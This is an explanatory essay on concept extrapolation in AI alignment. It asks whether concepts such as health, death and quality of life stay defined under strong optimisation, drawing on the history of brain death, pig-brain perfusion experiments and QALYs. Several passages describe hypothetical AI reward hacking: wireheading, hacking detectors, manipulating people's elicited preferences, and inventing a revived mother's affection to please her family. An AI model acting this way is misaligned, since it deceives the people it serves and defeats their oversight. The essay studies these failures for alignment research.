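# Concept extrapolation: do everyday human concepts stay well defined under strong optimisation?

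## What it means for a concept to stay well defined

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept from the situations in which someone learned it to new kinds of situations. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to human values. People give instructions in everyday words such as "health", "happiness" and "suffering", which they learned in a world where certain things usually happen together. A sufficiently capable machine could make a world where those things no longer happen together, and it is unclear whether the words would still determine what the machine should do there.

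When a family asks a hospital to "restore this patient to health", and the patient has pneumonia, everyone understands the request. The doctors give her antibiotics, her fever falls, her blood oxygen rises, and she feels better, gets out of bed and goes back to her work and friends. The doctors don't need to define health, because a treatment that causes one of these changes tends to cause the others. Given the same instruction, a system that can rebuild bodies and change what people want could give her lungs unlike any human's, or leave her in bed and remove her wish to get up. Each result would have some features of a healthy person and lack others, and the instruction doesn't specify which is better, because people who learned the word "health" never had to choose between such results.

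An *optimiser* is a system that searches for the actions that score highest on some objective. The hospital is, loosely speaking, an optimiser. The imagined system is a strong optimiser, meaning it can search widely and change the world a great deal.

A concept is well defined over a range of situations if competent users who know the facts have a settled verdict on whether it applies in each one. Hardly any everyday concept is well defined in every situation. For example, nobody can name the day on which a slowly recovering patient becomes healthy. This does no harm, because little depends on the exact day. Unclear boundaries start to matter when a lot depends on cases near them, and a strong optimiser might create such cases.

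### Bleggs and rubes

The standard illustration comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI. His essay *Disguised Queries*, on Read the Sequences, describes a worker who sorts objects from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for blue egg-shaped objects called "bleggs" and one for red cubes called "rubes". The worker notices that bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Nearly all bleggs glow faintly in the dark. Most bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium, both of which have industrial uses. Then a purple object arrives that is egg-shaped, furred and flexible. It doesn't meet the definition of a blegg because it isn't blue. The supervisor puts it in the blegg bin anyway, and she is right to do so because 95% of purple bleggs contain vanadium, compared with about 98% of ordinary ones.

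The other 2% are harder to classify. An object may look like an ordinary blegg but turn out, when scanned, to contain palladium. It belongs in the rube bin, but the worker should still expect it to glow in the dark, because palladium bleggs glow about as often as vanadium ones. Yudkowsky argues that "Is it a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions, such as which bin the object belongs in or whether it will glow, and that nobody would have a reason to care about the answer without some such question behind it. Calling an object a blegg answers all of these questions at once only if the features occur together, and otherwise the speaker has to say which question he means.

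"Health" works like this up to a point. It covers several questions, such as whether the patient will live, whether she is in pain and whether she can do the things she wants to do, and in an ordinary recovery the answers change together. But the factory's workers sort objects into bins by metal, a purpose they can state without using the word "blegg". Behind "health" there are several purposes, and people have rarely had to say how much of one they would give up for another. So splitting the word into its questions, which is enough to resolve the puzzle about bleggs, still leaves the family to decide how to weigh the answers.

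Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Rebecca Gorman think that most descriptive labels work this way: they pick out bundles of correlated features, and they fail when the correlations break down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) goes further and exempts only concepts that mathematics can formalise. This claim is stronger than the argument needs, and probably too strong to be true. "Gold", for example, names a kind of atom, so a chemist could tell that a lump with the right colour and weight but the wrong atoms is not gold. It is much less clear whether anything defines "health" or "suffering" in the way that a kind of atom defines gold.

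In the factory, odd objects turn up now and then by chance. A system rewarded for each blue egg would produce them deliberately, since paint is cheaper than vanadium. Armstrong gives the general reason in *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026): an optimising AI will search the strange edges of its goal for ways to score better, and those edges are also where the nominal score is likely to stop matching the result people wanted. An optimiser need not end up there, though. That depends on whether the strange cases score higher than the ordinary ones, which is partly a mathematical question.

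### Three ways for the instruction to go wrong

Suppose that the hospital pays its wards according to the pain scores that patients report on leaving. The score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the hospital wants. A ward can raise its income by sending everyone home on heavy doses of opioids. The scores then improve without the patients getting better, as anyone who visits them can see. This is proxy failure, in which the measure stops tracking the concept but people can still tell whether the concept applies. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. According to Franklin and colleagues, this happens because selecting for a high proxy value selects for both the goal and the difference between the proxy and the goal.

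Misgeneralisation can happen without anyone gaming anything. Franklin and colleagues recall a chest X-ray classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, but was in fact detecting chest drains. A chest drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. The classifier had learned the wrong one of two features that tended to appear together. A patient with a collapsed lung and no drain is *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the cases the classifier learned from, and is also exactly the patient doctors need it to find. Radiologists can easily judge that this patient has a collapsed lung, but the classifier applies the concept wrongly.

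Indeterminacy arises only with the more powerful system. A stroke has destroyed part of a patient's brain, and the system grows new tissue in its place. She walks, talks fluently and reports that she feels well, but she no longer cares for her husband or her trade, and she wants a life that she would once have found dull. Her scans are clean and her report is sincere, so no measure has failed, and the system has made no error that a doctor could point to. Her family may know every relevant fact and still be unable to settle whether the system has restored her to health, because the case is out of distribution for them too. Perhaps she is plainly healthy and the trouble lies in the word "restore", but her family meant that word as well as "health".

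A panel of well-informed people would be enough to tell these cases apart. They would agree about the patients on opioids and about the collapsed lung, and their verdicts would differ from the pain score in the first case and from the classifier's output in the second. They would have no verdict on the stroke patient, so there would be nothing to compare a measure with. A panel can also split because some members lack a fact, or because each side is certain but the two want different things, so a divided vote is evidence of indeterminacy but does not prove it.

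Armstrong groups these failures together. In *Value generalisation theory of change*, he treats a Goodhart problem as a failure to extend a proxy from the environment where it worked to one where it has become a target. He treats several other standard failures the same way, including wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the channel that delivers its reward. In the companion post, *Value generalisation Theory of Change: putting it into practice* (2026), Armstrong grants that the grouping is a judgement call and calls it the true crux of his programme. He is partly right, because in each case a description that worked in one setting stops working in another. But the grouping obscures the fact that the failures need different remedies. The hospital can replace the pain score with a better one, and engineers can add X-rays of untreated patients to the training data, but nobody can add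 correct examples for the stroke patient because nobody knows which examples are correct.

In 2020, Armstrong distinguished preferences that people have but have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are fundamentally underdefined. More human feedback helps with unexpressed preferences. If the family never mentioned that the patient is a singer and cares about her voice, a question will bring it out, and the answer will be much the same whoever asks and however they phrase it. When a preference is underdefined, people can still answer the question, but they aren't reporting a preference they already had. The stroke patient's husband might say one thing after looking at her scans and another after an evening with her, so even a thousand such answers would only give the system a record of how the interviews went.

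A strong optimiser makes this worse, since it has some influence over the interviews. *Value generalisation theory of change* points out that people will meet circumstances for which they have no present criteria of what counts as pressure or trickery. A system perfectly faithful to their current views could therefore steer their answers without breaking any rule they now hold. Asking people can still be useful, because they can decide questions that their existing views don't settle. But a system that treats such a decision as a report of existing views misinterprets it.

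### Splintering and extrapolation

Armstrong and Gorman distinguish four terms that they had earlier conflated. *Model splintering* happens when features and concepts that are valid in one world-model break down in the move to another. *Value splintering* happens when this also invalidates a goal, reward or preference stated in those terms. *Concept extrapolation* means extending a feature or concept from one world-model to another, which remedies model splintering. *Value extrapolation* is concept extrapolation applied to a value, reward function, agent's goal or similar concept.

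Their example of value splintering is a reward for reducing the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors across the Earth's surface. The reward ordinarily corresponds to what people want, but it no longer does if the AI hacks the detectors. In a footnote to a parallel example, about restricting an AI's power, they remark that one could equally say that the concepts stay the same and only the correlation between them breaks. This second description surely fits the gas example better, since everybody still knows what clean air is, and the case is a proxy failure. The two descriptions are not equivalent for the stroke patient, because there is no intact concept of restored health from which the measurements have drifted.

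A reader commenting on Gorman and Armstrong's definitions asked how model splintering differs from existing machine learning ideas such as underspecification, where one training procedure could return many predictors that perform about equally well. The two ideas overlap a lot for the X-ray classifier, which fitted its data as well as a true detector of collapsed lungs would have. They overlap less for indeterminacy, because underspecification concerns what the data leave open to a machine, whereas in indeterminate cases the question is also open to the people who would label the data.

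Splintering also has two sources, which the literature does not always distinguish. Franklin and colleagues describe it as a change in the environment. For example, once surgeons learned to stop a heart and start it again, the old definition of death no longer worked. Armstrong and Gorman describe a change in someone's model of the world, which can happen while the world itself stays the same. In Daniel Filan's 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong puts all such cases on one continuum. It runs from a car in a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to changes in the model's basic account of what exists, where it may be quite unclear what to do. An old concept can also have more than one successor. Inertial mass had to change when relativity replaced Newton's physics, and there was really only one way to change it, but the old idea of temperature has at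 least two successors, a quantity in physics and the felt sense of hot and cold. If "health" turns out to be like temperature, someone will have to choose which successor an instruction to restore health refers to.

Values have their own terms because people cannot drop them when they become awkward. Scientists refined the concept of heat and discarded vitalism, the doctrine of a special life force, without losing anything. Armstrong observes that an AI told to avoid human suffering cannot discard the concept of suffering just because its physics works without it. The AI has to redefine and extend the concept, and observation alone cannot settle the moral choices involved.

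A commenter on Armstrong's 2022 announcement *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI* mistook value extrapolation for coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's older proposal to work from what people would want if they knew more and were smarter. Armstrong replied that the older proposal extrapolates the person and derives values from the result, whereas his own proposal extrapolates features and concepts between models and can begin without any knowledge of human psychology.

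Armstrong introduced model splintering in 2020. Aligned AI, the benefit corporation that he and Gorman founded to work on value extrapolation, launched in February 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI* page. The next month, in *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, Armstrong called extrapolating values from one context to another the core bottleneck of AI safety research, and said that solving it was necessary and almost sufficient for alignment. The primer by Franklin and colleagues followed in 2023. In August 2026 Armstrong returned to the subject under the name *value generalisation*, by which he means an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that neither it nor any human has met.

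### The competing answers

On the bleakest view, everyday concepts break down under strong optimisation because they give clear verdicts only when certain features occur together, and an optimiser can separate those features. Others think that many concepts follow structure in the world, so that different learners would arrive at the same summary of it, a *natural abstraction*, and could apply it to new cases. On another view, nothing settles new cases in advance, and people extend a concept by deciding, as a parliament does when it amends a legal definition. Armstrong holds that extending concepts is a skill that humans have to some degree and that engineers could build into machines. A more cautious school would restrict the optimiser to familiar situations, where the old concepts still work. Some people believe that trained models already have the concepts. A participant in *Dialogue: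 Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* proposes that the leading language models came to grasp what it means to be good somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, whereas earlier models had only mirrored human values.

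## Health, revival and quality of life when technology changes the facts

Medicine has already faced this problem on a small scale. Ventilators kept hearts beating in people whose brains had stopped working, and health services needed to measure how good a year of somebody's life was. In each case, doctors, lawyers and philosophers had to work out what a familiar word meant once the facts behind it had changed. They found answers to some of these questions that most people could accept, but are still arguing about others.

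### Health

The philosopher Christopher Boorse made the best-known attempt to define health by facts alone. His biostatistical theory, from the 1970s, defines an organ's function as its typical contribution to survival and reproduction. A person is healthy if all her organs work at a level that is statistically normal for her *reference class*, meaning people of the same species, sex, age and race. Kingma's *What is it to be healthy?* (2007) gives the example of Tony Blair, who is healthy if his parts work as they typically do in white men of 53. Disease begins where a function falls a certain distance below the average for the class. Boorse concedes that this distance is a convention, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health*, but he bases the rest of the definition on biology.

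The theory needs reference classes because bodies differ. A testosterone level that is normal in a man is usually a sign of disease in a woman. Kingma objects that Boorse has no good way to say which classes to use. If very heavy drinkers were their own class, a damaged liver would be typical, and the drinkers would count as healthy. Boorse wants to exclude this class, but if his reason is that heavy drinkers have diseased livers, he is relying on the distinction between health and disease that he set out to define.

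Kingma considers other reasons Boorse could give for his choice of reference classes. Frequency doesn't justify it, because short-sightedness is common, while queen bees are rare and surely deserve a class of their own. Similarity doesn't justify it, since people with the same genetic syndrome resemble each other closely. A genetic basis doesn't work either, because genes produce Huntington's disease as well as males and females. Kingma concludes that the facts establish that she is a woman and that she is short-sighted, but not that "women" is a suitable class and "short-sighted people" is not. Somebody has to choose the classes, and that choice can depend on values. For example, Boorse's theory classes homosexuality as a disease because it interferes with typical reproduction. If sexual orientation were added to the list of reference classes, the theory would class homosexuality as healthy,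 and nothing in biology determines whether to add it.

Philosophers still disagree about this. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) replies that the charge of circularity relies on too strict a standard for theories, and that Boorse's defenders can resist the claim that personal or cultural values separate health from pathology. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) answers with a clinical example. When physicians diagnose low bone density in children, they adjust the comparison group according to what they already know about health and disease. A purist could respond that this only shows what doctors do, and that they are wrong to do it. But the objection is much harder to dismiss when the population itself changes.

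Boorse defines disease partly as function far below average, so a condition that nearly everyone has may not count. Critics raised this objection early on, using tooth decay as an example. His definition has a second clause for such cases, which also counts a function as diseased if environmental agents limit it. This would include a virus that cut everybody's lung capacity by a third. It would not obviously include an inherited defect that had spread to the whole species, because there would be no outside agent and no unaffected person to compare with. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends Boorse's definition in cases of poisoning by comparing the victim's digestion with that of an average unpoisoned person, which works well only if some people have not been poisoned.

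Suppose that average lung capacity is 100 on some index and that disease begins at 80. A strong optimiser then enhances 99% of people to an average of 150 and leaves the other 1% at 100. The new average is 149.5, and if the threshold for disease stays a fifth below the average, it rises to about 120. The people at 100 now count as ill, although their lungs haven't changed. Some readers will find this absurd, and others will point out that a person who can't keep up with a world built for 150 has a medical problem. A defender of the theory could avoid the result by fixing the reference class as, for example, humans in the year 2000. But Kingma's question about drinkers also applies to dates, because the defender would need a reason to prefer 2000 to 1800, when far more people had bad teeth and bad lungs.

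The constitution of the World Health Organization (1948) defines health as "a state of complete physical, mental and social well-being", which is more than the absence of disease. This definition doesn't compare people with each other, so a disease that everyone had would leave everyone unhealthy, which seems right. But the word "complete" sets a standard that hardly anyone meets now. Once enhancement is possible, it is unclear that anyone ever could meet it, because there may always be a further improvement to make.

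In 2011 Machteld Huber and colleagues criticised the word "complete" in the World Health Organization's definition of health, partly because it would make nearly everyone a patient and partly because it discounts the many people who live well with a chronic illness. They proposed defining health as the ability to adapt and self-manage in the face of social, physical and emotional challenges. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem had earlier held a similar view, that a healthy organism tolerates shocks and adapts to new situations. On this view, a population that shared a disease and coped with it could be quite healthy. Enhancement would matter only if it changed how well people cope, and whether the people left at 100 were healthy would depend on how well they coped.

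Under all three definitions, the patient with pneumonia is ill when she arrives and well when she leaves. They give different results if a machine meets every need before anyone feels it. Nobody would be in pain or lonely, but after two generations nobody could manage even a cold without help. These people would come close to the WHO's complete well-being but fail Huber's test badly. On Boorse's theory, they would be healthy compared with each other and perhaps diseased compared with their grandparents.

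A system rewarded under any one of these definitions would also have easy ways to score. Under Boorse's, it could make a patient at 75 count as healthy by bringing everyone else down to 80, which moves the line to about 64. Under Huber's, it could remove challenges that people might not manage, or persuade them to attempt less. The Stanford Encyclopedia records a similar worry about theories that define health as the ability to reach one's goals, since someone with very low ambitions would count as healthy because she is easily satisfied. An observer could see that the patient at 75 was no better, but closer observation would not settle whether the people whom the machine looks after were healthy.

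### How death acquired a second definition

Armstrong's favourite illustration of model splintering is the definition of death. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that has learned the pre-twentieth-century view that death is the stopping of the heart. It would arrest heart transplant surgeons for multiple killings. A stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain used to occur together, so people could define death by whichever was easiest to check. Once surgeons could stop a heart without causing the other two, people began to define death by the state of the brain. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if anyone learns to rebuild brains.

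A heart transplant involves two patients, though, and the donor's case is much harder than the recipient's. The recipient's heart leaves her body, but she clearly doesn't die and goes home a few weeks later, so the police AI has misgeneralised. The donor may or may not count as dead when the heart is removed. In May 1968, surgeons at the Medical College of Virginia took the heart and kidneys of Bruce Tucker, a Black man who had arrived at the hospital about twenty hours earlier with a brain haemorrhage from a fall. His family had not consented, and they sued for wrongful death. Clinton (2025) recounts in *Defining Death Anew* that the surgeons won in 1972 on the ground that Tucker was already dead because of the state of his brain. No American court had accepted that as a legal definition of death before.

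Clinton explains why nobody had needed one. Without the heart and lungs the brain dies, and without the brain a person stops breathing and the heart soon fails, so the failure of one always led to the failure of the other. The mechanical ventilator changed this, because patients with no awareness, no brainstem reflexes and no ability to breathe on their own could have a heartbeat for as long as the machine ran.

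In 1968 a Harvard committee under Henry Beecher proposed to treat such patients as dead and listed the signs by which doctors could identify them. Its main reasons were practical: the burden on patients and families, and the cost. Doctors then had no accepted way to withdraw treatment from a living patient who would never wake, but they could withdraw it once she was declared dead. The declaration also let surgeons take organs while blood was still flowing through them. The committee could propose all this without discovering what "death" had meant all along, and Beecher later wrote that only a very bold man would attempt to define it.

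The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that consciousness is what matters about being human, so a person dies when the parts of the brain that support it are permanently destroyed, even if she still breathes. Richard Roelofs replied that nobody doubts that a frog survives the loss of its cerebrum, and it is hard to see why humans should be different. At the other extreme, the neonatologist Paul Byrne and two colleagues held that only physical destruction of the whole brain counts as death, because any loss of function might be temporary. Most of the field settled on a definition between these two, the loss of all functions of the entire brain.

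Kansas had already passed a law in 1970 that gave two definitions of death, one based on the heart and the other on the brain, and explicitly mentioned transplants. Critics feared that it would let doctors judge donors by a different standard from everyone else. Two years later Alexander Capron and Leon Kass distinguished between the basic concept of death, general physiological standards, and the criteria and tests that doctors use at the bedside. They argued that the law should state only the standards, to avoid the philosophical question of what death is.

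The Uniform Determination of Death Act, which dates from 1980–81, follows this plan. It counts a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem. The act, as reproduced in *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, leaves the determination to "accepted medical standards", so that doctors can improve their tests without going back to the legislature. The drafters deliberately did not say how the two criteria are related. James Bernat, a neurologist, and two co-authors objected that a standard of death must work in every case, and proposed that all death is death of the brain, with the heart serving only as evidence. The drafters preferred agreement, and according to Clinton the act is now law in thirty-seven states.

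The history is more complicated than Armstrong's version. Lawyers extended the concept of death by joining a brain criterion to the heart criterion with the word "or", and they left open what the two have in common. Doctors still declare the vast majority of deaths by the heart criterion.

### "Irreversible" and "permanent"

The word "irreversible" has caused the most trouble since. *Donation after brain circulation determination of death* gives the standard distinction between irreversible and permanent loss of circulation. The loss is irreversible if no available technology could restore circulation, and permanent if circulation won't return because the heart won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it.

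The difference matters when people donate organs after doctors withdraw life support. After the donor's heart stops, the doctors wait a few minutes, declare her dead and begin to remove organs. They could quite possibly have restarted her heart, so the loss was permanent but perhaps not irreversible. The US Institute of Medicine has defended the practice by arguing that people commonly understand "irreversible" as "permanent", according to *Presumed consent for organ preservation in uncontrolled donation after cardiac death*. *Donation after cardiocirculatory death*, which calls for a moratorium, disputes this. Bernat cites Capron, who directed the commission behind the act, for the view that the drafters meant "permanent" from the start. But other members of the commission have said otherwise, and its report followed the word "permanent" with a description of tissue too damaged to recover.

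A newer technique, normothermic regional perfusion, makes the question harder. The team declares the donor dead, blocks the vessels that lead to the brain and then pumps warm, oxygenated blood through the rest of the body, which helps the organs recover. Critics ask how circulation can have stopped irreversibly in a body where it is running again, and whether blocking the flow to the brain makes the doctors complicit in the death. *Extracorporeal cardiopulmonary resuscitation dissemination and integration with organ preservation in the USA* argues that the patient was already dead by accepted standards before the pump was started. That is true, but the critics are questioning those standards. *Barriers and solutions for introducing donation after circulatory death (DCD) in Japan* reports that a consensus statement from the European transplant society uses the word "permanent" instead of "irreversible",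 and defines it as five minutes without breathing, together with circulatory arrest and no neurological response.

Evidence can resolve part of the dispute. A person loses consciousness and measurable brain activity within 30 seconds of an abrupt circulatory arrest, according to *Circulatory Arrest, Brain Arrest and Death Determination*, but brain function may return if blood flow is restored quickly. Shapey, Summers and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review to assess the possibility of return of cerebral and cardiac activity*, searched published reports of regional perfusion for abdominal organs and found no such return among 493 donors. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a true rate of 0.6% would still produce zero cases in 493 about one time in twenty, and a team can only record activity that it looks for. The result is also evidence only about whether donors wake up, not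 about whether a person whose heart could have been restarted was dead.

A strong optimiser would make both "irreversible" and "permanent" hard to use in defining death. If death must be irreversible, almost nobody would count as dead once a system could revive any reasonably intact body. A system told to prevent deaths could gain this ability and never use it. If death need only be permanent, whether someone is dead depends on whether anyone plans to revive them. Two women whose hearts stopped six minutes ago might be in the same physical state, but only one would be dead, because a team is on its way to resuscitate the other. A system told to prevent deaths on this definition could schedule a resuscitation for every corpse and keep postponing it.

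### The pig experiments

This matters in practice because bodies don't decay quickly and completely. *Clarifying the paradigm for the ethics of donation and transplantation* reports that laboratories can grow skin cells taken more than 24 hours after death, and that brain cells removed within eight hours have survived for up to 78 days. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) at Yale tested whether a whole brain could recover any function. They used the brains of pigs killed for food, 32 of them according to Greshko (2019) in *Pig brains partially revived hours after death*. Four hours after death, they connected the isolated brains to BrainEx, a machine that pumps a warm, oxygen-carrying fluid through the arteries in pulses like a heartbeat. The fluid has no blood cells but contains agents that protect tissue.

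The machine ran for six hours. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* reports that the blood vessels responded again, the tissue used energy, fewer cells died, the brain kept its structure, and a small number of neurons, tested outside the brain, showed synaptic activity. No organised electrical activity appeared across the brain as a whole, and *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain* takes this to rule out any recovery of consciousness. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the team had agreed beforehand to use anaesthetics and cooling to stop such activity if it appeared.

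In 2022 the same laboratory tested a larger system, OrganEx, on whole pigs. The researchers stopped the animals' hearts, left the bodies warm for an hour and then perfused them for six hours, while a comparison group received conventional machine circulation. Tissue in the heart, liver and kidneys was better preserved with OrganEx, and some cellular processes resumed. Again there was no organised activity in the brain.

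More recently, *Liver protects neuron viability and electrocortical activity in post-cardiac arrest brain injury* describes a circuit that adds a working liver to the perfused pig brain, and reports on the electrical activity of the cortex after delays of 30 to 240 minutes. *The Applications and Future Prospects of Organ Medicine*, a review, describes this line of work as having "restored signs of consciousness". That is a strong interpretation, because electrical activity in an isolated brain is far from being evidence of awareness.

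None of these pigs came back to life, and no one who knows the results seems to think they did. But the experiments make what counts as "irreversible" depend more and more on the date. *Scientific Justification of Cryonics Practice* notes that in the 1950s people considered a stopped heart final. The paper argues for freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, so it isn't a neutral source, but the historical record supports it on this point.

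The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, began to revise the act in 2020. Besides irreversibility, it had to deal with the phrase "all functions of the entire brain". Doctors can't reliably test for every function, and the brains of some patients who meet the usual criteria still regulate hormones. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* sets out the rival proposals. One would let doctors declare death even if hormone control continued. Another would define death by the permanent loss of brainstem reflexes, unaided breathing and the capacity for consciousness. Some physicians wanted to drop brain death altogether. The commission found no consensus and paused the work indefinitely in 2023, saying it would "continue to hope mid-level principles will become apparent". Clinton, writing at the end of 2025, thinks a revision will eventually be unavoidable,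 and that its drafters will have to take the philosophical stand that the drafters of 1980 avoided.

### What "revived" bundles together

Reviving someone is supposed to undo death, so the concept of revival has these problems and others. When paramedics restart a heart within a minute or two, the patient usually regains her heartbeat, awareness, memories and personality together, in the same body. In other cases, the patient regains only some of these.

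| Case | Heartbeat | Awareness | Memory | Character | Same body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt resuscitation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Irreversible coma on a ventilator | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Resuscitation with severe amnesia | yes | yes | mostly lost | largely | yes |
| Resuscitation with frontal brain damage | yes | yes | yes | changed | yes |
| Person rebuilt from a preserved brain | yes | yes | in part | in part | no |

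People have no trouble with the second row. Nobody would tell a family that doctors had revived a patient just because a machine kept her heart beating. The amnesiac and the patient with frontal damage are alive, and "revived" seems the right word for them even if relatives say they have lost the person they knew. When people use the word, they apparently give most weight to awareness and continuity of the body, but they have rarely had to choose between the two.

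The case in the last row forces that choice. *Cryopreservation of Animals and Cryonics* reports that some neuroscientists think long-term memory lies in the brain's physical structure, in the pattern and strength of its connections. If they are right, a well-preserved brain might hold a record of someone's memories long after its last cell has died. No one can read such a record today. Suppose a strong optimiser can, and it grows a new body and brain to match. It recovers 70% of the woman's memories and fills the gaps from her letters, her photographs and what her daughter says about her. She wakes, recognises her daughter and talks about her wedding, which is among the memories the optimiser filled in from those sources.

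Suppose a system tries to revive a woman who has died, and tells her family exactly what it did. The family may know all the facts and still be unable to say whether it revived her. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and the family may have had no view on that question before the system asked them. If the system built two of her, it would also be unclear whom "she" refers to when people say "she's back".

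A cruder danger would arise if the system scored its work by whether relatives accepted the result, because this would reward filling the gaps with what they most wanted to hear. A mother who had quarrelled with her daughter for years might come back affectionate. The family's approval fails as a proxy here, because an honest comparison with the old letters would show that the affection was invented. Fixing the proxy would still leave the problem of the missing 30%.

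### Quality of life

A health service choosing between paying for hip replacements and a cancer drug needs a unit that measures the benefit of both. The usual one is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. The number of QALYs is the time someone spends in a state of health multiplied by a weight for that state, where 1 is full health, 0 is as bad as being dead, and some states get negative weights. Ten years at 0.6 is 10 × 0.6 = 6 QALYs, the same as six years in full health. A treatment that raises the weight to 0.8 for those ten years adds 2 QALYs.

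The weights often come from a questionnaire called the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version each question has five possible answers, from no problems to extreme problems, which makes 3,125 possible states. The patient reports which state she is in, and other people, usually a sample of the public, decide how good that state is. In the time trade-off method, an interviewer asks people how many years in full health they would accept in place of ten years in the state. Someone who would accept six gives the state a weight of 0.6.

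The QALY scale stops at 1, so a woman who reports no problems on all five questions gets the same top score as a woman with twice her strength, no need of sleep and a deep enjoyment of everything she does. Once everyone scores 1, a system that maximises QALYs can gain by making people's lives longer but not by making them better. It would rank 101 years without problems above 100 years of the enhanced life. Economists could extend the scale by asking how many ordinary healthy years someone would give up for ten enhanced ones, and an answer of 15 would give a weight of 1.5. But the respondents would be valuing a life that no one has lived, and it is hard to see what would make 1.5 a better weight than 1.2 or 4.

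Signs of this difficulty already appear at the lower end of the scale, where people do have experience. In 1978, Philip Brickman and colleagues asked 29 people paralysed in accidents how happy they were. They averaged 2.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, against 3.82 for a comparison group. That gap of nearly a point hardly supports the common retelling of the study as proof that people get used to anything. In 2007, Richard Lucas used surveys that followed the same people for years and found that life satisfaction dropped after the onset of a disability and mostly stayed down. People adapt a good deal to some conditions and less to others.

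Patients commonly rate their own condition higher than healthy people rate it when they imagine it. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues compared people living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties, with people whose colostomy had been reversed. The former patients valued life with a colostomy much lower than the current patients did, and about as low as people who had never had one. Both groups of patients had lived with a colostomy, so lack of experience can't explain the difference between them. Perhaps former patients forget how well they coped, or perhaps current patients make the best of their condition. The study doesn't show which group's ratings a health service should use.

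Researchers use the term *response shift* for changes in the standards behind a patient's answers. Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz distinguished three kinds in 1999. A patient may recalibrate, so that a pain she once called severe now seems moderate. She may reprioritise, and care more about her family and less about her work. Or she may reconceptualise, and come to mean something different by a good life.

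Asking patients to rate their past a second time can help detect a shift in their standards. Suppose a patient scores her quality of life at 5 out of 10 before an operation and 7 after it. The surgeon then asks her to score the earlier period again by her present standards, and she gives it 7 as well. By those standards nothing improved, and the two extra points came from a change in her standards. The method can't prove that a shift took place, because people misremember how they felt, but it shows how a score can rise without the patient's life getting better.

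The three kinds of shift call for different treatment. If the patient has only recalibrated, meaning that she uses the numbers differently, a better questionnaire might correct for it. If she has come to care about other things, there may be nothing to correct, because her score went up when her life came to fit what she wants. Whether her life is better then depends on which priorities we judge it by, her old ones or her new ones.

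Ordinary illness changes people slowly and without anyone intending it, but a strong optimiser could change them deliberately. The EQ-5D gives some protection against this, because the public sets the weights and a patient who can't walk should still report that she can't. But "usual activities" means whatever is usual for her, so if the optimiser has removed her wish to leave her bed, she can truthfully report no problems with them and no anxiety. A service that let patients set their own weights would have even less protection.

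### Where a new definition worked

Some of these cases are proxy failures. A person's lungs don't improve when other people's get worse, and a mother assembled to please her daughter is a fraud. A score that rises only through recalibration and a system that prevents deaths by rescheduling resuscitations are also proxy failures. Other cases are indeterminate: the people left at 100 in an enhanced population, the generation that a machine looks after, the woman rebuilt from a preserved brain, and the patient whose priorities have changed. A QALY weight above 1 is probably indeterminate too.

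The patient on a ventilator in 1968 also looks like a case of indeterminacy, but people still reached a workable definition of death. It helped that doctors and courts had narrow questions to answer, chiefly whether to turn off the machine and whether to take the organs. It also helped that they had really only one new condition to classify, and that most professional bodies could accept a middle position. Similarly, the QALY works as a convention for sharing out a budget, and its upper limit does no harm as long as nobody's health exceeds it.

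There is no agreed definition of health, but this hardly affects clinical work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Germund Hesslow argues that most clinical decisions don't depend on whether a condition is a disease, because the doctor only needs to know how to improve the patient's state. This approach is sensible in a hospital, where there is usually little doubt about what would count as an improvement. It would be less help to a system deciding whether to give people lungs of 150.

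How quickly new cases arrive may matter as much as how hard they are to settle. The United States took about twelve years, from the Harvard report to the uniform act, to settle the legal status of one new kind of patient. Better resuscitation and perfusion then raised another set of cases, which the commissioners worked on for three years before stopping.

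## The case that everyday concepts break down under strong optimisation

In medicine, the hard cases came about by accident. Nobody built the ventilator in order to create patients who were neither clearly alive nor clearly dead. On the bleakest view of strong optimisers, such cases would stop being accidents, because a system looking for the highest score would have a reason to create them. No single author sets out the whole argument in this form, but Armstrong, Yudkowsky and others supply the parts:

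1. Everyday labels such as "happiness" name bundles of correlated features.
2. The features occur together because of how the world now is.
3. A strong optimiser changes the world and searches options that people would not consider.
4. The options that score highest on its stated goal tend to be ones where the features come apart.
5. In those cases, applying the concept gives the wrong verdict or no verdict.

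Premises 2 and 3 are empirical claims about what causes the correlations and what a given system can and will do. Premise 4 is partly mathematical, but how often it holds depends on the goals and options that real systems have. Premises 1 and 5 are mostly about what words mean, but researchers can also test them by measuring whether the features occur together and asking people about cases where they don't.

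### Happiness as a bundle

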